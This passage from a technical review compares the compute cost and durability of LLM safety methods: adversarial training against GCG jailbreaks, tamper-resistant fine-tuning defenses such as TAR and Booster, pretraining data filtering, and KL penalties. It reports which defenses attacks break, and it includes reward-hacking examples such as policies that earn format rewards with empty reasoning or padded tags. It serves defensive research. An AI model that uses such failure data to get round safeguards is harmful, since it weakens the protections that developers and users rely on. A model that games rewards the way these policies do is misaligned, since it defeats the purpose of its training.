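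CAT uses roughly a hundredth of R2D2's compute, but Zephyr still lost 1.8 points on MT-Bench with it, slightly more than with R2D2. The attacks seem to cause at least some of the lost ability. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2B with CAPO's loss but no attacks, its score on an easy science test rose by 9.4 points, whereas it fell by 2.6 with attacks. But training without attacks gave almost no protection, so a developer can't leave them out.

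They also tried a one-step version of CAPO, which needs a quarter of the passes. On Gemma, it reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version, but losses on the knowledge tests were slightly larger. This is encouraging, but it covers only one small model and one attack, and the paper doesn't report a multi-step embedding attack on the one-step model, which is the test that exposes catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers.

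Thorough testing now takes more compute than training. At 20 minutes per attack, running GCG on 40 prompts takes about 13 GPU-hours, some 19 times as long as training the model with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues say they used only 40 prompts because the attacks take so much compute. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that models can look more robust than they are when the attacker runs only a small search. They allowed up to 512 search steps with 256 candidates in each.

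### Attacks on hidden states

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further in, from the embeddings to the numbers passed between two of the model's layers. In the version that He and colleagues use, training minimizes

L(f(x), y) + λ · max L(f(x; H̃), y)

where H̃ replaces the hidden states at one layer and must stay within a set distance of the real ones. The backward pass of the attack can stop at that layer instead of running all the way to the input, which saves a little.

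He and colleagues tested LAT on binary text classifiers, not chat models. With eight attack steps, the inner search took about two thirds of the compute. Even if the search took no compute, training would therefore be at most about three times as fast.

They made two changes. First, they ran the attack on a surrogate, a copy of the model without a quarter of the neurons in its MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). Second, they trained only a small low-rank correction to the hidden states at one layer. The correction has at most 0.02 percent as many parameters as the model. The table shows the results on movie reviews.

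| Model | Operations per example, LAT (10¹²) | Cheaper version (10¹²) | Saving | GCG success, LAT | GCG success, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 167.0 | 139.8 | 16% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.4 | 39.2 | 41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28.6 | 19.6 | 31% | 14% | 33% |

The savings average 29.6 percent, and the paper says they come "at a moderate cost in robustness". "Moderate" is generous, since attacks succeeded at least twice as often on every model and seven times as often on the largest.

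The average also combines different setups. By the paper's formula, the Llama figure corresponds to a surrogate with nothing removed. Removing a quarter of the MLP neurons should have lowered that figure to about 118, a saving of 29 percent. On Qwen, the lower-compute version attacked a later layer than ordinary LAT, which shortens the backward pass. At the same layer, the saving would have been about 32 percent. Operation counts also predicted running time poorly on Qwen, where the measured step was only 12.7 percent shorter. The clearest gain was in memory use, which fell by 57 percent on Pythia and 74 percent on Qwen.

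The surrogate can fail as abruptly as the single-step attack did on images. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26 to 33 percent, and removing half raised it to 89 percent. When the quarter was chosen at random instead of by influence on the loss, GCG succeeded 95 percent of the time, about the same as with no defense. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high in every case, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the failures.

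Token-level training was clearly best on one task, PasswordMatch, in which the model decides whether two short strings are the same. GCG succeeded 92 percent of the time with no defense, 88 percent after LAT, 52 percent after the lower-compute version and 4 percent after a version of R2D2. The prompts have only 12 to 20 tokens, so ten adversarial tokens change much of the input, and small shifts in the hidden states apparently imitate that poorly. On movie reviews, LAT beat R2D2 on every model while using far less compute, though He and colleagues ran R2D2 for only four to seven rounds. They also tested with only ten rounds of GCG, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all of these models.

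### Compute to reach a set level of robustness

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much adversarial training models of different sizes need. They trained classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters in rounds, adding 200 new GCG attacks each round. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more total compute because each round required more.

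Adversarial training used very little compute compared with pretraining. On a spam-detection task, adversarial training with 0.001 percent of the pretraining compute cut the success rate of a fairly weak attack from 50 percent to under 10 percent.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a stricter target. A 128-step GCG attack could succeed at most 10 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean text could drop by no more than two points. All 16 runs on the spam task met this target. The compute needed grew as N^0.60, while pretraining compute for these models grew in proportion to N, so the overhead fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters. The trend may somewhat favor large models, because the small ones trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened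 more slowly, which could have inflated their compute totals.

Canale also looked at models that Howe and colleagues had trained on random tokens, an attack that takes much less compute than GCG. None of these models reached the target, and GCG succeeded at least 15 percent of the time against the best of them. Comparing the two attacks by compute per step would not show this.

Reaching a robustness target once isn't enough, because attackers can also use more compute. At every model size that Howe and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest it could eventually reverse. Training against suffix attacks also didn't reliably protect models from attacks at the start of the prompt, so some of the effort has to go into covering more kinds of attack.

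### Is the cost prohibitive?

For a company that pretrains its own models, the published figures don't support calling compute overhead a barrier. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations, or roughly 190,000 hours on an A100 at 40 percent of its top speed. R2D2's 128 hours are 0.07 percent of that, and R2D2 is the more compute-intensive method. Ordinary LAT on a million examples takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, at the rate He et al. report for Llama-3.1-8B. Pretraining a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes over 4,000 times as many.

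More elaborate schemes use compute in the same range. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (Li and Song, 2027) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other for four rounds, using a tree search to find new attacks. A run with a 7-billion-parameter model takes 48 GPU-hours on H800 processors, excluding the compute OpenAI's servers used to run GPT-4 as the judge.

The complaint makes more sense coming from a university group. Xhonneux and colleagues trained small adapters on compressed models and say that limited compute kept them from trying models of 70 billion parameters or more. The largest model in any of these experiments has 33 billion parameters. Li and Song used it in a comparison of model sizes, where training time rose with size and the defended models stayed about equally robust. None of these experiments shows how the methods behave on a model ten times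 larger, although compute per pass should grow roughly in proportion to the parameter count.

Long inputs could increase the compute overhead of adversarial training more than large models do. CAT was trained on sequences of at most 256 tokens. An AI agent that reads web pages and emails may have 100,000 tokens in its context, and a prompt injection can appear anywhere among them. Each attack step would then process about 400 times as much text, not counting the extra compute for attention. At that length, even ten steps per example take a lot of compute, and a GCG search is infeasible for most purposes.

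For short chats, lost usefulness looks like a bigger deterrent than compute. A drop of one or two points on MT-Bench would be hard to accept in a commercial product however little compute the training took, and attacks that needed less compute didn't remove it. The loss isn't fixed, though. Li and Song's defended models refused 1.5 to 2 percentage points more harmless prompts than the originals, and their helpfulness scores fell by less than 0.2 out of 10. They used different models and tests from Xhonneux and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that using extra compute for more varied attacks may preserve some usefulness. If so, developers can partly trade compute for usefulness, and choosing the attack that needs the least compute may produce a model that refuses more harmless prompts.

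Tamber and colleagues trained reward models and search models with a mixture of one-step embedding attacks, token swaps, typos and inserted sentences. To limit the compute, they picked one of the text changes at random for each example. The combination made the models more robust and even better at their ordinary task. The reward models also reduced reward hacking when used to train a policy. The extra passes occur while training the reward model, so the reinforcement learning steps take no longer than before.

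## Experiments on safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Adversarial training on inputs assumes that an attacker can only send the model text. Once a developer publishes the parameters, no outside filter or monitor can prevent further training, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the parameters themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat further training as the attack. Their attacker has access to every parameter and a limited budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers who could pay for a large part of pretraining, since those attackers could train their own unprotected model.

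### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict dangerous knowledge, this safeguard pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text toward random vectors. When it was used alone, fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy on a set of biosecurity questions from 27.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, to an average of 61.6 percent.

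The second stage repeats the following procedure 750 times:

1. Start from the current parameters θ₀ and pick a simulated attacker. In the biosecurity runs there were six, with different data and learning rates.
2. Fine-tune for K = 64 steps, as the attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. At points along the way, measure a tamper-resistance loss on text the attacker didn't train on, and add up the gradients.
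4. Return to θ₀ and apply the summed gradient, together with one that preserves ordinary abilities. This is the outer update.

The whole objective is

min_θ λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, L_retain penalizes damage to harmless abilities, and the two λs set the balance. Training a starting point by what happens after further training is called meta-learning. Researchers usually want a starting point from which a model learns quickly, whereas TAR looks for one from which the attacker learns slowly.

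The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When the researchers maximized the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few inner steps and then fell back, so this barely hindered the attacker. Maximizing entropy, which means making the model's next-token predictions as uncertain as possible, worked better. By the end of training, it hindered the attacker at all 64 steps.

### What the first-order approximation drops

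Let A be the attacker's loss, D the defender's loss and α the attacker's learning rate. With plain gradient steps and an inner loop of two,

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇A(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇A(θ₁)

The defender needs the gradient of D(θ₂) with respect to θ₀, which by the chain rule is

(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁)∇D(θ₂) = ∇D(θ₂) − α(H₀ + H₁)∇D(θ₂) + α²H₀H₁∇D(θ₂)

Here I is the identity matrix, and H₀ and H₁ are the Hessians of the attacker's loss at θ₀ and θ₁. The first-order approximation keeps only ∇D(θ₂) and drops the terms that describe how a change in the starting point would alter the attacker's gradients.

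In a one-parameter example with attacker loss A = θ², defender objective D = −θ², attacker learning rate α = 0.1 and θ₀ = 1, two attacker steps move θ from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. The first-order gradient is −2 × 0.64 = −1.28, while the exact gradient is −1.28 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.82, so the approximation has the right sign but is 56 percent too large. With the same curvature over 64 steps, the exact gradient would be less than a millionth of the approximate one, so the extra computation could leave the defender with almost no training signal. In a real model, curvature differs between directions, so the approximation also changes the direction of the update.

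Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to θ₀ because differentiating through it may not be feasible. By the earlier operation count, which assumed one loss measurement per inner loop, this approximation cuts the extra work from 1,158N to 390N per token. They suggest measuring the loss at every fourth step, which makes 16 measurements per loop and raises the 390N figure to 480N.

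Another shortcut saves more compute. Training against attacks of every length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 inner steps if each attack ran separately. The researchers instead run one 64-step attack and treat the points along it as shorter attacks. This takes 64 inner steps in total, though the attacks aren't independent samples.

### Fitting the method on eight processors

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight 80-gigabyte A100s, splitting the parameters, gradients and optimizer data across them. Each simulated attack needs a fresh optimizer because the attacker starts without any running averages, and the outer update uses a separate optimizer. At four bytes per number, two running averages for 8 billion parameters take 64 gigabytes, so the researchers moved the outer optimizer's data to CPU memory before each attack.

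Implementations of first-order meta-learning usually average the losses from all the inner steps and run one backward pass, so they must keep the record of every forward pass, known as a computation graph, in memory until the end. Tamirisa and colleagues instead run a separate backward pass for each loss and add the result to a stored gradient. Memory no longer grows with K, and the processors need no extra communication because each adds up its own share of the gradient.

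The paper gives no total running time, but it can be estimated. The 750 outer updates contain 48,000 attack steps and about 12,000 loss measurements. If each uses 64 sequences of 256 tokens, the length used for one of the biology datasets, the total is 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. At 40 percent of an A100's top speed, this would take about 105 GPU-hours, or 13 hours on the eight processors. Pretraining a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 15,000 times as many operations. Longer sequences or slower hardware would raise the estimate, but not enough to make TAR a large expense for a company that pretrains its own models. However, the researchers warn that larger models would need further work to reduce the overhead.

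Increasing K from 8 to 64 used more compute, and the longer inner loops held off a 1,000-step attack for longer. Raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 also strengthened protection, lowering accuracy on the biosecurity questions after attack from 39.9 to 35.2 percent. This change took no extra compute, but it reduced general accuracy from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

### Vaccine and Booster

Other researchers simulate much less of the attack. They consider a company that fine-tunes its model on data its customers upload, some of which may be harmful. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) observe in *Vaccine* that such data shifts the model's hidden states. Their method finds the small shift that most damages the model's safe answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. This takes two forward and backward passes per step. On Llama 2 7B, step time rose from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, while memory rose only from 38.45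 to 38.57 gigabytes.

*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes Vaccine's memory overhead as significant and shifts only selected layers. Given those measurements, most of the memory problem must come from ordinary fine-tuning, not from what Vaccine adds.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a single harmful training step. Their method minimizes

f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

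where f is the loss on safe answers and h the loss on harmful ones. The bracket measures how much the attacker would gain from one step. Its exact gradient contains a Hessian, which they remove with the same first-order approximation as TAR. Three passes remain, one on safe data and two on harmful data.

The reported timings cover the whole alignment stage. Each run makes 20 passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 10, for a total of 10,000 steps. The times per step below are the reported times divided by 10,000. RepNoise, an earlier method, trains the model to represent harmful text as random noise.

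| Method | Whole stage | Per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.54 hours | 0.19 s | 49.3 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.06 hours | 0.38 s | 50.5 GB |
| Booster | 1.86 hours | 0.67 s | 57.9 GB |
| RepNoise | 2.69 hours | 0.97 s | 72.5 GB |

After fine-tuning on customer data that was one-tenth harmful, the ordinary model gave unsafe answers to 33.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 28.3 percent with Vaccine and 8.3 percent with Booster. Doubling the share of harmful data raised Booster's figure to 25.5 percent. Huang and colleagues argue that the overhead is acceptable because the company incurs it only once and can use the resulting model for millions of fine-tuning requests. Booster adds only 80 minutes, which would probably be acceptable even without this argument.

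### Newer methods

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. They train the model so that its gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions, which means each step toward harmful answers also reduces general competence. Optimizing this objective directly requires second derivatives, so they use a finite-difference estimate instead, like the one in the gradient penalty. Adding the objective still roughly tripled training time, from 43.7 to 135.7 in the paper's units.

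In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the average score on general tasks fell only slightly before any attack, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, but dropped below 30 percent after the most intense one. If the small initial drop holds up, tamper resistance doesn't have to cause as large a loss of ability as TAR does. Wang and colleagues say limits on compute kept them from testing very large models.

Not all work from 2026 aims to reduce compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the simulated attacks, while *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defenses erode when training continues.

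### How long the protection lasted

In the corrected results for TAR, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2 percent across 26 attacks, compared with 61 to 66 percent for other methods and 70.5 percent for the undefended model. The results for refusing harmful requests were weaker. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training. TAR scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for ordinary refusal training.

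The biosecurity figures reflect two corrections that Tamirisa and colleagues made after the paper's first release. The data meant to preserve ordinary abilities had contained hazardous text, and a software problem had made the test attacks too similar to the training attacks. With both fixed, protection was consistent for 500 fine-tuning steps, but at 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the attacker's data, as outside researchers had found.

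*TamperBench* ran these methods through a common set of tests. It searched for the most damaging settings of each attack and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models in the main comparison reached at least 0.74. The published TAR model lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounts for 8 points of the 27-point gap, and wrong answers account for the rest.

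The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on two others. With Booster, harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models where they report this comparison. Targeted Vaccine left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09 and didn't keep them safe.

Tuning helped against a much weaker attack, closer to what some of these methods were designed for. After tuning, Booster cut harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. That might be useful to a company that controls how its customers fine-tune, but a developer who publishes the parameters can't control how strong an attack is.

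### Filtering the pretraining data

Fine-tuning cannot quickly restore dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. For some models they removed every flagged document, and for others they removed only the flagged documents that a small classifier selected.

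The full two-stage filter used 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model. About two-thirds of that went to running a large Llama model to prepare keywords and training examples for the filter, a step that takes the same compute regardless of the protected model's size. For a model ten times larger trained on the same data, the filter would use about 0.08 percent as much compute as training.

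The overhead is again larger when measured in GPU time than in arithmetic operations. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18 percent of the 15,632 needed to train one model. The keyword search runs on CPUs, so many of the H100s may have sat idle. A developer can also reuse the filtered data for later models.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the post-training defenses in the comparison withstood, with no observed loss of unrelated ability. However, filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped, but no combination withstood the strongest test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*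 (2026) still lists tamper-resistant protection for models with search tools as unaddressed. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so applying it to a finished model requires a new pretraining run.

### Cost or durability

O'Brien and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the question because they explained why they left TAR out of their comparison. They called it "computationally expensive and delicate", and also cited outside findings that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities. They listed compute first, but they were pretraining several models at more than 15,000 GPU-hours each. If the estimate of roughly 100 GPU-hours for TAR is even roughly right, they had enough compute to run it, and their filter probably took more arithmetic than TAR would have.

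The safeguards' limited durability and the harm they do to model ability explain low adoption better than compute does. Booster takes little compute, but it still fails against full-strength attacks. In the *TamperBench* tests, it also lowered one Llama model's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14, or by 0.08 after tuning. Compute may still slow the research, because a group that lacks the compute for long inner loops or large models can't test whether they would fix these problems.

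Developers have shown more interest in filtering. O'Brien and colleagues list several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that mention filtering harmful content from pretraining data, though none gives precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, describes built-in safeguards as a whole as "early-stage and technically demanding". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that some newer approaches, such as mathematically verifiable security limits, have not been demonstrated on frontier models.

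Weak incentives may also matter. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public indication that leading open-weight developers rigorously evaluate the safety of their models. A developer who doesn't measure how a model behaves after tampering has little reason to give up compute or accuracy to change that behavior.

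## Experiments on the KL penalty and its estimators

By operation count, the KL penalty adds less to a training step than any other method in the comparison, and for years it was a standard part of reinforcement learning on language models. The policy maximizes

E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Calculating it exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is impossible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Developers instead estimate the divergence from the rollouts they already have, which takes one forward pass of the reference model.

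### Three ways to estimate the divergence

The blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimates of the KL divergence. For a token sampled from the policy, r is the reference model's probability of that token divided by the policy's.

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = (log r)²/2
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The average of k1 is correct, but single values vary widely and are negative whenever the reference model assigns the token a higher probability than the policy does. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds r − 1 to k1, a term that averages zero, so k3 keeps the correct average, and it is never negative.

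Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no". The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The exact KL divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193.

| Estimate | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
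| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.196 |

k1 is noisiest when the two models are close. In Schulman's test with two nearly identical bell curves, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. With curves further apart, k2 was 25 percent too high on average. k3 therefore looked like the best choice, and DeepSeek used it in GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

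### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Training uses the penalty's gradient, and an estimate of the penalty that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trace the problem to the two ways the policy's parameters affect the average. The parameters change both the value of the estimate for each response and how often the policy produces that response.

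A developer can add the KL estimate to the loss and let the software differentiate it. The software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so the resulting gradient captures only the change in the estimate's value. The developer can instead subtract the estimate from the reward, which captures only the change in how often each response occurs. In general, the correct gradient is the sum of both parts.

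In the yes-or-no example, suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of "yes" to σ(θ). The exact gradient of the divergence is 0.222, and a positive value means training pushes the probability of "yes" back toward 0.5. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learning mathematics. The table compares those results with the gradients in the yes-or-no example.

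| Estimate and position | Average gradient in the example | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.222 | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss (as in GRPO) | 0.300 | Stable, with lower accuracy |

Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, because its gradient averages zero. In the example, putting k3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign, which pushes the policy further from the reference model. This may help explain the collapses.

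The GRPO version does restrain the policy, but for a single token, its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. This weights tokens by how often the reference model would produce them, so it puts little weight on behavior that the reference model almost never shows. If a token is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, the correct penalty discourages it with a weight of log 1,000, or about 6.9, while the GRPO version uses a weight of 1 − r, which can never exceed 1.

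This could matter a lot for reward hacking. Suppose the reference model produces a hack once in a million responses, the hack earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and β is 0.1. Under the intended penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β) and hacks about 2 percent of the time. Under the swapped penalty, the best policy hacks 90 percent of the time, according to Tang and Munos' formula. The calculation treats a whole response as a single choice, and real training rarely reaches the optimum, but the two penalties clearly don't protect equally well against hacking at the same β.

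Responses with many tokens add another error. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the divergences at later positions. A loss that handles each token separately omits this effect, even if it uses k2, which has the correct gradient for a single token. The estimates also assume that the tokens came from the policy being scored. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 doesn't estimate either divergence on tokens from any other source. Asynchronous training routinely uses such tokens.

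At a penalty strength of 0.05, Alibaba's Qwen model scored a relative 6 percent higher on mathematics and 19 percent higher on unrelated science questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Meta's Llama model, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. Shah and colleagues used an exact check of the final answer as the reward, so their experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking, but they do show that a developer can improve on the common version of the penalty without more compute, since every variant in the table needs the same reference pass. Tang and Munos list the widely used TRL and Open Instruct libraries among the projects that the mistakes may affect, so some of the penalty's poor reputation may come from faulty versions of it.

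### Less noisy estimates

k1 and k3 use only the probability of the token that the policy happened to pick, although both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use all of them. At each position in a sampled response, their method calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, and then adds up the results. Only the choice of earlier tokens is still random. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization, and it never makes an estimate noisier.

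The method adds little arithmetic. It needs a few extra operations for each entry in the vocabulary, while a model with an internal width of 4,096 already does about 8,000 to compute that entry's probability. Memory is the larger concern. Storing 32,000 probabilities for each of a million tokens takes about 64 gigabytes per model at two bytes each, compared with 2 megabytes for the probabilities of the sampled tokens alone. Processing the batch in slices avoids most of this but complicates the code.

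Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which they trained to write positive movie reviews. The method reduced the standard deviation of the KL estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. They then trained 18 models with this method and 18 with the standard one, at a range of penalty strengths. The new method produced 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. Nobody has shown that the benefit is as large for modern models, where noise in the reward may matter more than noise in the penalty.

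### Training with and without the penalty

In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with images. Its score on MathVista, a visual mathematics test, rose from 57.8 to 64.1 percent without the KL penalty and to 60.5 percent with it. The model without the penalty learned faster at first, but its score later declined, and it did worse on general tests throughout. Hong and colleagues attribute this to forgetting.

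They kept the benefits of both approaches by weakening the penalty only on correct answers to hard problems. If only one of the policy's eight answers to a problem was correct, that answer received 29 percent of the usual penalty, and if half were correct, each correct answer received 74 percent. This raised the MathVista score to 66.1 percent with the same reference pass. A uniform penalty seems to have restrained the policy most where it had something new to learn.

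In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught models to answer questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Training collapsed without a KL penalty, but a penalty strength of just 0.0001 prevented the collapse. The evidence is a single pair of reward curves, and the researchers suggest that the result may be specific to the task. Such a weak penalty didn't stop reward hacking. The policy earned the formatting reward with empty reasoning sections, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded its answers with extra tags.

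Shah and colleagues found that, on a code-reasoning task with fresh rollouts, the policy did best without a KL penalty. In asynchronous training, where the rollouts came from versions of the policy up to 20 updates old, using the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty. A developer who trains asynchronously may therefore keep the penalty for stability, even if the reward is hard to exploit.

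The clearest evidence of the trade-off between safety and learning speed comes from image generation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two automatic rewards. One checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number and arrangement, and the other checks whether it shows the requested text. To detect reward hacking, the study also scored the images with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training. The original model's images scored 9.70 on HPSv3.

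| Reward used in training | Method | Score on that reward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (2,000 steps) | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Objects (2,000 steps) | KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Objects (2,000 steps) | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |
| Text (600 steps) | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| Text (600 steps) | KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| Text (600 steps) | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |

Without a penalty, the model produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds that still scored well on the training reward. The KL penalty prevented this but left the training reward 13 points lower on objects and 6 points lower on text. The paper describes the gap as over ten points at the same compute budget, which is true only for objects.

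The runs had equal numbers of steps, so the gap comes entirely from how much the policy learned in each step and excludes the time for the reference pass. A separate experiment on counting objects shows the same effect at different penalty strengths. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 77 percent without a penalty, 56 percent with a strength of 0.01 and 41 percent with 0.04. More training might close these gaps, or the penalty might permanently hold the policy below the higher scores, in which case no amount of compute would close them.

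GARDO applies the penalty only to the images that the training reward ranks much higher than two small independent reward models do, which are about 10 percent of the total. It also updates the reference model from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their batch. It matched the training reward of the runs without a penalty and avoided most of the damage to image quality. Most of the learning that the ordinary penalty prevented was therefore not reward hacking.

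The reference pass takes little compute by comparison. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) added a similar forward pass to GRPO to measure how likely each answer would be without its question. Over 200 steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, the update phase rose from 15.13 to 15.20 GPU-hours. The total fell from 48.08 to 46.64 because the new reward also shortened the answers. The shorter answers offset part of the time added by the extra pass, but that time can't have been large.

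### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, cast doubt on the penalty's value even when it works as intended. Their experiments used the gold-model design that Coste and colleagues later borrowed. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

d(a − b log d)

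where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and then falls. With a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, which requires no reference model during the update. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

In a later result more favorable to the KL penalty, Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model gave a significantly higher true reward than keeping it fixed, even though the proxy rewards were similar. How much reward hacking the penalty prevents therefore seems to depend on how developers apply it, though Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing it with the gradient penalty.

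In theory, a KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, without being any better than that model.

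For example, suppose the reference model's chance of producing a response overrated by more than z points is 1/z². One in 100 million of its responses is then overrated by more than 10,000 points. A policy that produces such responses 1 percent of the time gains at least 100 points of reward on average, with a divergence of only 0.13. If the chance were e^(−z) instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 100, and a moderate penalty would prevent it.

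Kwa and colleagues tested several open reward models and found errors that appeared to be light-tailed, so the problem may not affect current reward models. It also can't arise when the reward comes from a checker that outputs only 0 or 1. For that case, Moya and colleagues point out that the penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. The policy will rarely hack if the reference model rarely does and the divergence stays small. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behavior can change by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02, and the inequality sets no limit at a divergence of 2 or more. The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues used to compare estimates had a divergence of 6.76.

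### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

The KL penalty compares the policy's choices with the reference model's one at a time, which can miss how small differences add up. Suppose an AI agent can delete a file at each of 100 steps. The reference model has a 0.1 percent chance of deleting it at each step, and the policy has a 3 percent chance. The divergence is only about 0.07 per step, but the chance that the agent deletes the file by the end rises from about 10 to 95 percent. Harmless changes in wording can also add up to a large divergence.

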